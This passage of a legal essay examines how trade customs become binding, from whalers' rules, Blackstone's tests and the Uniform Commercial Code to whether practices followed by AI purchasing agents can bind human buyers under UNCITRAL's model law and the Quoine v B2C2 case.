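Even this system depended on its members' circumstances. Many dealers belonged to the same religious communities and had family in the trade, so a bad reputation hurt them in their community and family as well as in business. Barak Richman, another legal scholar, later described how trust among dealers had weakened as the industry became more global.

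Bernstein found a more formal system in a 2001 study of the American cotton trade. Merchants and textile mills wrote detailed rules on quality, delivery and damages, and their arbitrators applied these rules closely instead of asking what traders usually did. Associations could expel a member who refused to pay an award and tell the other members why. The system worked well, but it is weak evidence that unwritten habits can govern a trade, because the traders had largely replaced such habits with written rules.

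### Whaling and the people outside the trade

Whalers came closer to making rules by habit. Zdybel's *Spontaneous norms in law and economics* lists three features of spontaneous norms: they grow out of practice, community members enforce them individually, and each member decides whether others have complied. Whalers in the open ocean had no committee to write rules and no tribunal nearby, but they still had to decide who owned a whale when one crew harpooned it and another killed it. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found in a 1989 study that their answers depended on the kind of whale.

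| Whale | Difficulty | Whalers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right whale | Slow, so a crew could usually keep a line on it | A crew owned the whale only while a line connected it to the crew's boat |
| Sperm whale | Fast and strong enough to drag a boat under | The first crew to harpoon the whale owned it while that crew stayed in close pursuit |
| Finback whale near Cape Cod | Sank when killed and washed ashore days later | The killer owned the whale but paid a fee to whoever found it |

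Ellickson used these rules to support the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop norms that increase their total wealth. Each rule was simple enough to avoid most quarrels and rewarded the crew that had done the hardest part of the work. The historian Robert Deal later challenged this account in *The Law of the Whale Hunt* (2016), finding that whalers' customs were less settled than lawyers had assumed and that captains often ended disputes by compromise.

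Even if Ellickson is right, a rule that suits a group's members can harm everyone else. The whalers' rules determined who owned each whale but didn't limit how many they killed. Suppose 20 ships hunt the same whales. A whale is worth $2,000 today, but leaving it to breed would add $3,000 to the fleet's future catches. A crew that spares it loses $2,000 and gains only one-twentieth of the future benefit, or $150. Every crew therefore kills the whale, and the fleet loses $1,000 overall.

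That calculation leaves out people outside the fleet. American whalers reached the Bering Strait in 1848 and killed most of the region's bowhead whales over the following decades. Iñupiat and Yupik communities relied on those whales for food but had no part in the whalers' rules. The person who found a dead finback on a beach did better because the whalers needed that person to send word. Outsiders seem most likely to benefit from a group's rules when the group needs something from them. Similarly, suppliers accommodate buyers without agents only while enough of them remain.

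### Written rules for letters of credit

A private group can also write down its practices and let people adopt them by contract. An exporter may not want to ship goods before being paid, and the buyer may not want to pay before the goods ship. With a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the exporter once it receives specified documents, such as an invoice and a carrier's receipt. Banks in different countries need to agree on how to check those documents.

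The International Chamber of Commerce, a private business organisation based in Paris, first published rules for letters of credit in 1933. The current version, UCP 600, took effect in 2007. Cafaggi (2022), in *Custom and law in transnational commercial contracts*, treats these rules as a leading example of codified usage, meaning commercial practice that an organisation has collected and written down. The rules apply when a letter of credit states that it is subject to them, and the parties can change individual terms.

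One rule gives a bank up to five banking days after receiving the documents to decide whether they comply. The previous version of the rules allowed a reasonable time of up to seven banking days. Unlike the 30-second limit on quotes, this deadline is written down, so a customer can look it up in the rules that the letter of credit names.

Written rules can be hard to refuse. Almost all banks use UCP 600, so a small exporter has little chance of negotiating a different system. Cafaggi explains that a trade may prefer to adopt such rules collectively because an association can depart from the law's default rules on behalf of all its members, which saves thousands of businesses the expense and effort of negotiating the same change separately. But this also gives the association's drafters considerable influence over people who are not members.

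### Whether AI agents meet the same conditions

The trades that regulated themselves successfully could usually tell who had broken a rule, pass that information on and make exclusion costly. Most also had a small or organised membership and could turn to the courts if private pressure failed. AI agents would make some of these conditions easier to meet and others much harder.

Stable identity is the most difficult requirement to meet. A diamond dealer cannot easily take on a new identity, but a developer can rename an agent in seconds. Suppose that a cheat can refuse to pay damages and start again with a clean record at a cost of *R*. The cheat will then pay only if the cost of paying, *f*(*J*), is no more than *R*. That cost must be at least *α* − 1 to deter cheating, so *R* must be too. In the $100 example, a new identity would have to cost at least $200. If it costs $5, a trader can cheat,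 ignore the judgment, open a new account and come out $195 ahead.

Traders can respond by distrusting newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when people can change their names freely, newcomers may have to accept worse treatment until they establish a record. A marketplace could require a $200 deposit from each new agent, but that would also burden an honest small firm using an agent for the first time. Attaching the record to the agent's principal would be better because the principal can't change identity as easily, though even a principal can form a new company.

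Copying and retraining raise further problems. If one of a thousand identical agents cheats and only that copy's record shows it, the other 999 keep clean records, although they may well act the same way in the same situation. After retraining, an agent's good record may no longer describe how it behaves. People change too, but rarely as suddenly. A useful record would therefore have to identify the principal and also show the agent's model version and instructions, which developers may not want to disclose.

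Shared records should otherwise be easier for agents to keep and use. A merchant might have spent hours asking about a stranger, whereas an agent could check a database before every deal with almost no effort. Agents can also trade so often that the next deal is worth nearly as much as the present one. If *δ* rises to 0.999 in the $100 example, future honest trade is worth almost $80,000, far more than the $200 gained by cheating. This deters cheating only if the principal intends to stay in business and so has future trade to lose.

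Keeping records about people also conflicts with privacy. The Personal Agent Protocol gives each company a separate identifier for a person, which protects that person's privacy but makes it harder for companies to warn one another about someone who cheats. Agents in Vaid's experiments sometimes copied even cheating attempts that had been rejected, so a shared register might do better to name those who broke a rule without describing how they did it.

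Platforms and card networks can already exclude people by blocking their accounts. But a ban deters cheating only if the person can't do just as well elsewhere. Kadens describes a German merchant, Tideman Bloumeroot, whom the Hanseatic League expelled in the fourteenth century. He became a moneychanger in Bruges and died one of the richest men in town. In *Pre-Modern Credit Networks and the Limits of Reputation* (2015), Kadens also questions whether the need for a good reputation is enough to keep people honest. A banned agent's principal might move to another marketplace, unless the marketplaces share their ban lists.

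Sharing blacklists can break the law if businesses use them to suppress competition. In the 1930s, American dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild inspected shops, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the boycott. If AI developers agreed to have their agents avoid certain sellers, they could face similar objections, even if they said the agreement was meant to prevent fraud.

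Agent markets have far too many users to resemble a diamond club. But there are far fewer major developers, and a few companies could agree on rules more easily than millions of principals could. That would make the rules easier to enforce but also increase the danger to outsiders. Ogilvie found in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished when rulers provided services to everyone and declined when rulers favoured privileged groups.

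Courts are harder to replace. If a diamond dealer ignores an arbitration award, a court can seize the dealer's money and stock, but an AI agent generally owns nothing. Deleting a dishonest agent does not compensate its victim, and the developer may have another copy running within minutes. A judgment helps the victim only if it is against a person or company that can pay.

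## When courts treat a practice as binding

A court can give a practice legal effect by finding that it is a custom that is already law in a particular place, by reading it into a contract as trade usage, or by accepting a new kind of commercial document because merchants already treat it as valid. The tests differ most in how they apply to someone who had never heard of the practice.

### Blackstone's tests for local custom

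English law has long allowed a town or manor to keep customs that differ from the law of the rest of the country. The jurist William Blackstone set out seven requirements for such a custom in *Of the Laws of England*, a chapter of his *Commentaries* (1765).

| Requirement | Blackstone's explanation or example |
|---|---|
| Immemorial | The custom fails if anyone can show when it began |
| Continuous | Villagers who don't water cattle at a pool for ten years keep their right to do so, but if the right itself lapses for a day, the custom ends |
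| Peaceable | Custom rests on common consent, which is missing if people have always disputed it |
| Reasonable | A custom can keep cattle off the common until 3 October, but not until the lord puts his own cattle there, because he may never do so |
| Certain | Land can pass to the nearest male relative, but not to the "most worthy" one |
| Compulsory | A custom can make everyone pay towards a bridge, but a custom of paying if one likes is no custom at all |
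| Consistent | One neighbour can't have a customary right to a window over a garden if the other has a customary right to block it |

Under the first requirement, a custom came to need a history going back to 3 September 1189, the date of Richard I's coronation. Duxbury (2017), in *Custom as law in English law*, traces this date to a statute of 1275 that barred people claiming land from relying on possession before Richard's reign. Lawyers then adopted the start of his reign as the beginning of legal memory. Hardly anyone could prove that a custom was that old, and by the later fourteenth century judges were increasingly telling juries to infer its age from use throughout living memory. A custom that had clearly begun after 1189 still failed, as the 30-second limit on quotes would.

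A jury usually decided whether a local custom existed. In London, the mayor and aldermen certified the city's customs to the court instead, but they could not do so if the city stood to gain, as when it claimed a right to collect tolls.

Customs of the whole kingdom needed no such proof. Blackstone equated them with the common law and called the judges its "living oracles", whose past decisions were the best evidence of what the customs were. This gave judges considerable freedom. Duxbury notes that in 1606 Edward Coke declared digging for saltpetre to make gunpowder a custom of the realm, although gunpowder production in Britain began only around the mid-fourteenth century. Critics such as Jeremy Bentham and John Austin thought examples like this showed that judges were making law while claiming to find it.

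### Usage of trade in a contract

Commercial contract law requires much less. In the United States, the main rule is section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted with some variations. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* gives New York's version.

A usage of trade must be regular enough for the parties to expect it, but it need not be old or universal. Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, explains that the Code's official comments deliberately relaxed the old English tests. Under the comments, a usage can be new, and it can qualify if "the great majority of decent dealers" observe it, even if some others do not.

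A party that wants to rely on a usage must still do four things:

1. Give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise.
2. Prove, as a matter of fact, that the usage exists and how far it extends.
3. Show that the other side works in the trade, or knew or should have known of the usage.
4. Show that the usage can reasonably stand alongside the contract's express terms, which otherwise prevail.

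The parties' own conduct, under this contract or earlier ones, also outranks a usage. But a usage can give ordinary words a surprising meaning. Farnsworth cites an 1832 English case in which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200, and a 1932 American case in which "minimum 50% protein" included 49.5%.

Courts have disagreed about when a usage conflicts with a contract's express terms. In 1969 a New York court heard a dispute over a petrol station's franchise, which either side could end on 90 days' notice. The operator wanted to show that oil companies customarily renewed a franchise unless the operator had broken the contract. The court refused to hear the evidence because the contract already covered termination. Two years later, a federal appeals court considered a contract for at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year. After prices fell, the buyer had ordered less than that. The court held that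 the buyer could try to prove that the fertiliser trade treated such figures as mere projections, since the contract did not say what would happen in a falling market. Both courts asked whether the usage was consistent with the contract, but the second interpreted consistency much more broadly.

Two international texts use similar tests. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980) governs many sales between businesses in different countries. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, written by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, are model rules that parties can choose for their contract and arbitrators sometimes apply. Both texts hold parties to usages they have agreed to and practices they have established between themselves, and both go further, as the table shows.

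| Rule | What the practice must be | Does it bind a party that didn't know of it? | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code, section 1-303 | Regular enough in a place, vocation or trade to justify an expectation | Yes, if the party works in the trade or should have known | Conflicting express terms prevail |
| UN sales convention, Article 9(2) | Widely known and regularly observed in international trade, for that type of contract in that trade | Yes, if the party ought to have known | The parties can agree otherwise |
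| UNIDROIT Principles, Article 1.9(2) | Widely known and regularly observed in international trade by parties in that trade | Yes | The usage does not apply where that would be unreasonable |

### Consent and ignorance

Lawyers disagree about whether a usage should bind someone who never agreed to it. In *Reimagining usages of international trade in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Praštalo (2025) contrasts two theories. Under the subjective theory, a usage binds only those who have agreed to it, so it cannot bind a party that has not heard of it. Socialist countries generally preferred this view, and Serbian law still lets a usage displace statutory default rules only if the parties expressly say so. Under the objective theory, a usage that passes the legal test is a norm in its own right and binds people whether or not they know of it.

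Praštalo imagines two companies that sign a contract when neither knows of a certain usage. One of them later discovers the usage and sees that it would help. The objective theory, unlike the subjective theory, allows that company to hold the other to the usage if nothing in the contract conflicts with it.

The UNIDROIT Principles follow the objective theory. The UN convention is harder to classify, because it treats the parties as having "impliedly" agreed to a usage. But a court applying it asks only whether they knew or ought to have known of a widespread practice, not whether they really agreed. Praštalo suggests that the convention may differ from the objective theory only superficially. The usual justification for both is that people in a trade reasonably expect others to follow its common practices. Holding newcomers to those practices also gives them a reason to learn them quickly.

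The words "ought to have known" still protect some people. Farnsworth's American cases suggest that much depends on whether the party belongs to the trade:

- In 1979, an appeals court held a fabric buyer to a trade association's definition of "first quality", although the buyer was not a member and did not know the definition.
- In the same year, another appeals court excused an inexperienced painting contractor on its first substantial construction job, because it had no reason to know of the usage.
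- Courts have also refused to hold a film processor's retail customer to usages among processors, or a plumber to a usage among estate agents.

A firm that buys building supplies every week therefore has a weaker excuse for not knowing the trade's customs than a homeowner who buys them once. Using an intermediary can remove that excuse. In 1955 the Utah Supreme Court held that a customer who has a broker trade on a stock exchange is subject to the exchange's rules and customs, whether or not the customer knows them.

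### How English judges absorbed merchants' practice

An implied contract term can affect the people who made the contract, but some commercial practices also take rights away from outsiders. Suppose a thief steals a note that promises £100 to whoever holds it, and sells it to a buyer who pays a fair price and suspects nothing. Someone who buys stolen goods ordinarily has to return them, but if the note is negotiable, the buyer can keep the £100 and the original owner bears the loss. The owner never dealt with the buyer, so no agreement between them can explain this result.

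Lord Mansfield, chief justice of the King's Bench from 1756 to 1788, applied that rule to a stolen banknote in *Miller v Race* (1758), reasoning that people treated banknotes as money in the ordinary course of business. In commercial cases he often used special juries of London merchants, some of whom served repeatedly. He questioned them about how their trades worked, dined with some of them, and used what he learned to state general rules. Earlier judges had tended to leave the whole case to the jury, whose verdict settled the dispute but set no rule for later cases.

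Once the courts had settled a point, Mansfield stopped hearing evidence about it. In *Edie v East India Company* (1761), he let merchants testify about whether a bill of exchange could still change hands after an endorsement that left out the words "or order". The court then ordered a new trial, because earlier judgments had settled the question and merchants could not contradict them. After a practice became law in this way, a change in what merchants did was no longer enough to change the law.

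Some judges resisted merchants' innovations. In the early 1700s, Chief Justice John Holt refused to treat promissory notes like bills of exchange and complained that the goldsmiths of Lombard Street were trying to dictate law to the courts. Parliament sided with the goldsmiths in 1704.

The disagreement arose again in *Crouch v Crédit Foncier* (1873). A thief stole a company's bond, payable to whoever held it, and Crouch bought it in good faith. The company refused to pay him. A jury found that the market treated such bonds as negotiable, but Justice Colin Blackburn held that this was not enough. He reasoned that two parties cannot agree to deprive a third of his property, so a usage that works by implied agreement cannot do so either. Only the ancient law merchant could make a document negotiable, and these bonds were too new to be part of it.

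*Goodwin v Robarts* (1875) rejected that limit. Goodwin had left some scrip with his stockbroker. These certificates entitled the holder to foreign government bonds once all the instalments had been paid. The broker pledged them to a bank for his own loan and went bankrupt. Bankers and dealers had treated such scrip as negotiable for over 50 years, and Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn held that the bank could keep the scrip. He traced the history of bills, notes and cheques to show that the law merchant had always grown as courts accepted new practices, and he saw no reason why it should have stopped. The House of Lords upheld the result in 1876, partly on the narrower ground that Goodwin had let the broker appear free to dispose of the scrip.

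Later judges followed Cockburn. By 1898 an English court had accepted company bonds much like Crouch's as negotiable. In *Edelstein v Schuler* (1902), Justice Bigham added that nobody needed to prove such bonds were negotiable any longer, and that the number of transactions behind a usage mattered more than the number of years. In *Contracts*, Bederman (2010) regards merchant custom as still a robust source of rules for business communities.

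Bigham's view suits a market in which thousands of deals take place every hour. But speed worsens a difficulty Blackburn had identified, because the faster a usage forms, the less time outsiders have to learn of it before a court enforces it against them.

### The paradox of opinio juris

English law enforces a trade usage only if the people who follow it regard it as binding. People often do things regularly without thinking that they have to. A supplier, for example, may always accept late returns because it wants to keep its customers, without believing that they have a right to make them. In an English reinsurance case of 1983, Lord Justice Slade distinguished what a trade does "as a matter of grace" from what the parties have a legal right to demand.

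International law similarly treats a custom among states as binding only if the practice is general and states believe the law requires it, a belief called opinio juris. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom required states to divide the seabed along a line equally distant from their coasts. Several states had done so, but the International Court of Justice found no sign that they had felt legally obliged to.

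The requirement leads to a paradox. Suppose traders begin a practice that no law requires. It can become law only if they believe the law already requires it. If they are wrong, the custom owes its existence to a mistake. If they are right, the law existed before their belief, so the belief cannot have helped create it. Mattei-Gentili (2026), in *Proving Customary Norms*, reports that the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio saw only one satisfactory solution, to drop opinio juris altogether.

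Commercial law has largely done this. Section 1-303 requires only that people follow a practice regularly, and the UNIDROIT Principles add only that it be widely known. Praštalo quotes the English lawyer Roy Goode, who objected that such tests cannot distinguish an obligation from a habit, a courtesy or a convenience. Under them, the supplier's customers could gain a right to return goods late because it had generously let them do so. Goode suggested a middle course, in which a court asks whether the trade considers the usage relevant to the parties' commitments to each other.

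Another reply, from Mattei-Gentili, is that the mistake does no harm, since a norm that began in error can guide people just as well afterwards. That may be true of a single custom, but it would be strange if every new custom depended on a whole community getting the law wrong.

Mattei-Gentili's more promising reply changes what the participants have to believe. It draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who separates the expectation that others will do something from the belief that others think one ought to do it. States or traders can hold the second kind of belief about a practice before any law exists. This removes the circularity, because their belief is about what the group expects, not what the law says. The legal philosopher John Finnis offered a related answer in 1980, arguing that participants need only judge that a common rule would be desirable and that this practice would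 make a suitable one.

A court should probably look at how people react when someone departs from a practice. If those who depart from it make excuses and others criticise them, the group probably treats the practice as a norm. If others merely adjust their own plans, it may be only a habit. However, people also make excuses for bad table manners, so this evidence alone cannot show which norms are law.

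### Hart and Fuller on law without a legislature

H. L. A. Hart argued that judges and other officials decide which norms are law through a "rule of recognition", their shared practice for identifying valid law. In Britain, for example, they accept Acts of Parliament as law. They could also accept certain customs.

John Austin argued in the nineteenth century that a custom was only "positive morality" until a court or legislature adopted it. Hart replied that a statute is law before any court applies it. Otherwise, the first person to break a new statute could object that it had not been law at the time. By the same reasoning, if officials accept certain customs as a source of law, those customs are also law before a court applies them. Austin's followers could say that Parliament tacitly approves a custom when it lets a court's decision stand, but Hart pointed out that Parliament may just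 be busy with other things.

Ronald Dworkin objected that Hart never said what test officials might use to pick out the customs that count as law. Duxbury finds such a test in English history, the rule that a custom must have lasted since time immemorial. Lawyers and judges developed this test without a statute, so the test for customary law was itself a custom.

On Hart's account, a practice can have authority without legislation, but only if officials accept that kind of practice as a source of law. Millions of traders could follow a rule for years without making it law. Nobody enacted the rule of recognition itself, so even a legislature's authority ultimately rests on a practice among officials. Mattei-Gentili points out that a court may mistakenly declare a custom that never existed, and the resulting rule is still valid law, though its source is the judge rather than custom.

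The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave officials a much smaller role. In *Human Interaction and the Law* (1969), he argued that law can grow out of stable expectations between people who deal with each other. Fuller held that A has an obligation to B if A's conduct gives B good reason to expect A to act the same way in future, and B sensibly arranges his affairs around this. If the pattern spreads through their community, it becomes general customary law. A court that enforces it recognises an obligation that the parties' own conduct created. Fuller's account also avoids the paradox of opinio juris, because B relies on what A has done and needs no belief about the law.

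The two accounts can treat an outsider very differently. The buyer at the small building firm never gave any supplier reason to expect an answer within 30 seconds, so Fuller would find it hard to explain why the buyer must give one, at least until the practice had spread through the buyer's own community. For Hart, the obligation would depend on the tests officials use, and a test such as Article 1.9 could bind such a buyer anyway.

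Fuller's account better explains why a practice might deserve respect, since people would suffer if others suddenly abandoned it. But stable expectations can also be harmful. Sellers that keep prices high because each expects the others to do the same have arranged their affairs around one another's conduct, and no court should require them to continue. Hart's account can exclude such a practice if officials' tests exclude it, but it doesn't specify which tests officials should adopt.

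### What courts accept as proof

Under any of these theories, a court needs a reliable way to establish what people in a trade actually do. Karl Llewellyn, the principal drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, doubted that an ordinary trial would provide one, because each side would choose a friendly witness. A 1941 draft therefore had merchant experts decide questions of trade practice, somewhat as Mansfield's juries had done, but the final Code left this out.

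*Custom in the Courts* (Bernstein 2015) examined how American parties prove usages. Bernstein began with 173 disputes over sales of goods that courts decided between 1970 and 2007, and obtained details of the evidence in 103 of them. In 68.4% of the cases that went to trial and in which the court found a usage, the only evidence of it was testimony from the parties or their employees. Expert witnesses testified in at most 31.5%, and probably fewer, because Bernstein could not always tell experts from other outside witnesses and counted them together. Courts admitted written trade codes in only 6% of the cases. No one used statistics in any case to show how regularly a trade followed the alleged usage.

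Outside evidence made little difference to the result. Courts found a usage in 85% of the trials with testimony only from the parties' side and in 73% of those with an outside witness or a trade code, a gap that could be due to chance. In a 1974 Montana case, a seller of used farm machinery claimed that dealers in its trade did not give warranties on used combine harvesters. One employee, who had worked with farm machinery for 40 years, answered "no" when asked whether such warranties were customary. Another agreed that the company's policy was fairly standard. The court accepted the usage on that evidence. By contrast, in Blackstone's time the City of London could not certify a custom from which it stood to profit.

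Better data would not solve every problem. Bernstein imagines a seller who has promised to deliver 100 bales of hay a month at $50 each. The market price rises, and the seller delivers only 85. A survey of 100 similar contracts shows the following.

| Bales delivered under a contract for 100 | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| 80 | One third |
| 100 | One third |
| 120 | One third |

A court might conclude that the trade allows a variation of 20 bales either way. But the buyers may have accepted 80 bales only because they trusted the seller to send 120 the next month. That reason doesn't apply to a seller who keeps back 15 bales to sell at a higher price and doesn't expect to deal with the buyer again. The survey records what traders tolerate while they get on well, which they might never have promised in a contract.

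Published decisions are also an unusual sample, and parties may have offered stronger evidence in cases that ended before a decision was published. Bernstein answers that in about three-quarters of the cases studied, the opponent argued that the law did not allow the usage evidence, not that the evidence was too weak. The strength of the evidence therefore probably had little influence on which disputes led to published decisions.

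Defenders of the Code's approach, including Jody Kraus and Steven Walt in 2000, argue that usages save businesses the expense of writing down everything they take for granted. Courts will sometimes misread a trade, but they also make mistakes when they read a contract by its words alone. The question is which approach costs less overall. Let *s* be the drafting cost that a usage saves on each contract, *q* the share of contracts that end in court, *e* the additional risk of error and *L* the loss from an error. Relying on usages is worthwhile when

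*s* > *q* × *e* × *L*

Suppose treating usages as binding saves $50 per contract. If one contract in 1,000 ends in court, the risk of error there rises by 20 percentage points, and each error costs $100,000, the expected loss is $20 per contract. That is less than the saving, so defenders of the approach could be right even if courts handle usages badly.

Kraus and Walt assumed, however, that experts and statistics would keep errors rare, and Bernstein's figures undermine this. Bernstein also doubts that the $50 saving exists. Firms that fear an unexpected usage may write longer contracts to exclude it, and one leading book of legal forms recommends a separate clause for each excluded usage. Bernstein would largely abandon trade usages in contracts between businesses. Praštalo describes a more moderate group of scholars who would keep them but scrutinise the evidence more strictly. Bernstein's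 study supports the moderate position more directly, because Bernstein measured the quality of the proof and not what firms spend on drafting.

### When a whole trade falls short

Defendants in negligence cases often argue that everyone else in their business did the same thing. Even if they prove it, they may still be liable, as *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court decision, shows.

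In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs had taken shelter. These two tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters did not hear the warnings. The tugs' owner argued that most companies did not supply radios to their tugs either.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts had to decide for themselves what care required. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have kept the barges out of the storm. The case did not fully test this principle, because Hand also found that there was no settled custom to overrule, since some tugs carried radios and others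 did not.

Contract law gives common practice more weight. The Code's comments presume that a commercially accepted usage is reasonable, while the UNIDROIT Principles make an exception if applying the usage would be unreasonable. Giving practice more weight here makes some sense, because parties to a contract can usually exclude a usage they dislike, whereas the people whose coal was on the barges had no say in whether tug companies bought radios.

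## Whether a practice carried on by machines can bind people

The rules on usage assume that people carry on the practice. In the 30-second case, software wrote the quotes and let them lapse. The only person involved was the buyer at the small building firm, who accepted a $4,000 quote after two minutes and learned that the price was $4,300. If the firm sued for the $300, a judge would have to ask whose offer it was, whether the agents' habit could have shortened the time to accept it, and whether the buyer accepted in time.

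### Whether the buyer accepted in time

The supplier could argue that its quote was not an offer, since courts often treat a price quotation as an invitation to make one. On that view, the buyer's reply was the offer, and the supplier was free to turn it down. The argument is weaker here because the quote went to one buyer and named a price and a quantity, and the supplier's software set stock aside for that buyer.

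If the quote was an offer, the supplier could have withdrawn it, but a withdrawal generally has to reach the buyer before the buyer accepts. The supplier's software does not withdraw the offer by releasing the stock and recalculating the price without telling the buyer, so the supplier has to show that the offer had expired.

An offer with no stated deadline lasts for a reasonable time. Under the UN sales convention, courts must consider the circumstances, including how fast the seller's chosen means of communication is. A quote that software sends in a fast-moving market should therefore lapse sooner than one sent by post. But two minutes is a short time for a person who has to check quantities with a colleague, so without the agents' practice, the buyer would probably win.

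The supplier could offer the practice as one of the circumstances that show what time is reasonable. This requires less proof, but it lets the judge weigh the practice against the fact that this buyer was a person. Or the supplier could argue that the practice is a usage that fixes the deadline at 30 seconds. A usage normally binds people because their contract implicitly includes it, which is a problem here because the parties disagree about whether they made a contract at all. The UN convention avoids this problem by applying usages to the formation of a contract as well as to its contents.

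### Whose offer it was

The supplier can't disown the quote by pointing out that no employee saw it. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the software did or the terms it reached. A person and a program can also form one if the person does something, such as clicking a button, that they have reason to know will complete the deal. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so although it would hold the supplier to its software's quote, it wouldn't settle how long the quote lasted.

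UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, deals with the same problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 covers attribution, the step of treating a machine's action as a particular person's:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, perhaps by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure applies.
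2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected result is not enough by itself to prevent attribution.

The official guide to the Model Law lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, and the usages of the trade. The user doesn't need to know about each operation. A company that only provides the system to others is not automatically its user, so if a shopper sends Meta's Muse to buy something, the shopper, not Meta, would ordinarily be the buyer.

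Under Article 8, which states may leave out, one party can't rely on the other's automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. Suppose a fault makes the supplier's software quote $4 for the $4,000 order. Any builder would notice the mistake, so the supplier probably would not be bound by the quote. A builder quoted $4,000 would have no reason to suspect anything.

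Suppose the software mistakenly confirms the buyer's late order at $4,000. The supplier could disown the confirmation only if the buyer should have known that the supplier did not expect to sell at that price after 30 seconds. The guide says that trade usages help show what a party could reasonably have expected. The agents' convention could therefore affect the outcome under Article 8 even if it never became a term of any contract.

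A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. A firm would need to check UNCITRAL's table of enactments (UNCITRAL, 2026) for the country whose law governs its contract. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, which aims to help Commonwealth countries adopt this model law and UNCITRAL's other recent ones.

### What the programmer knew

Attribution determines whose offer it was, but many contract law rules also depend on what a party knew. The best-known case on this point is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

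Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making orders, which are standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed the software, foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders to calculate from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

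On 19 April 2017, Quoine's failure to update some of its systems set off a chain of automatic steps:

1. Quoine's own program stopped placing new orders, so few prices were left on the exchange.
2. From those prices, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed.
3. It bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.
4. The best price available was B2C2's fallback.

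In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, although its terms described a completed order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer, Boonen. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, it asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and whether he had acted to exploit that mistake. It considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. Boonen had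 set the price to keep the software running when orders were scarce, and the majority found no mistake that could undo the trades. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing them.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Mance thought such a trader would have seen a fundamental error at once, so the law should allow the trades to be undone.

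*Quoine* was about mistake, not usage, but its two approaches suggest different ways to decide whether a firm should have known its agents' practice. A court following the majority would ask what the people who set up the firm's purchasing agent knew or should have known about the 30-second limit, while a court following Mance would ask what a reasonable buyer would have understood after seeing how the agents behaved. Mance's approach would make it easier to hold a firm to a practice that none of its staff had noticed.

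The majority also relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An agent built on a language model may respond differently each time. It also has no single programmer. One company trains the model, another may build the purchasing agent, and the principal gives it instructions. Quite possibly, none of them knows about the 30-second limit.

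### Which trade, and whose belief

A usage must belong to a trade, and how a court defines that trade can decide the case. Suppose 1,000 firms buy building supplies online. Three hundred of them use agents, which place 90% of the orders and all keep to a 30-second limit. The practice covers 90% of orders but only 30% of firms. Justice Bigham, who counted transactions in 1902, might find a usage. The comments to the Uniform Commercial Code refer to the great majority of dealers, which suggests that a court should count firms.

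A court could also find that the trade contains two groups. Praštalo discusses Bernstein's example of the American timber trade, where a "2×4" had different dimensions in the West and the South, and for wet and dry wood. Bernstein takes such disagreements as a sign that usages are largely a myth, but Praštalo replies that each group had its own usage. Similarly, buyers' agents and suppliers could have a 30-second usage that doesn't extend to people who buy by hand.

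Software is unlikely to meet the English requirement that those who follow a usage regard it as binding, so that belief would have to come from people. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own, and the drafters avoided the word "decision" for what such systems produce. They considered a rule under which a user's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and how the user put it into operation, but left the question to judges.

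A supplier's manager who builds the stock system around the 30-second limit and complains about late orders may well regard the limit as binding. Most of the buyers' principals have never heard of it, so their silence can't show that they accept an obligation. If they learned of the limit and kept using their agents in the same way, that would be better evidence.

The international rules pose a related difficulty, because the UN convention and the UNIDROIT Principles require a usage to be widely known, and hardly anyone knows about this one, however many agents act on it. The Uniform Commercial Code has no such requirement, so its test is the easiest of these for a machine-made practice to pass.

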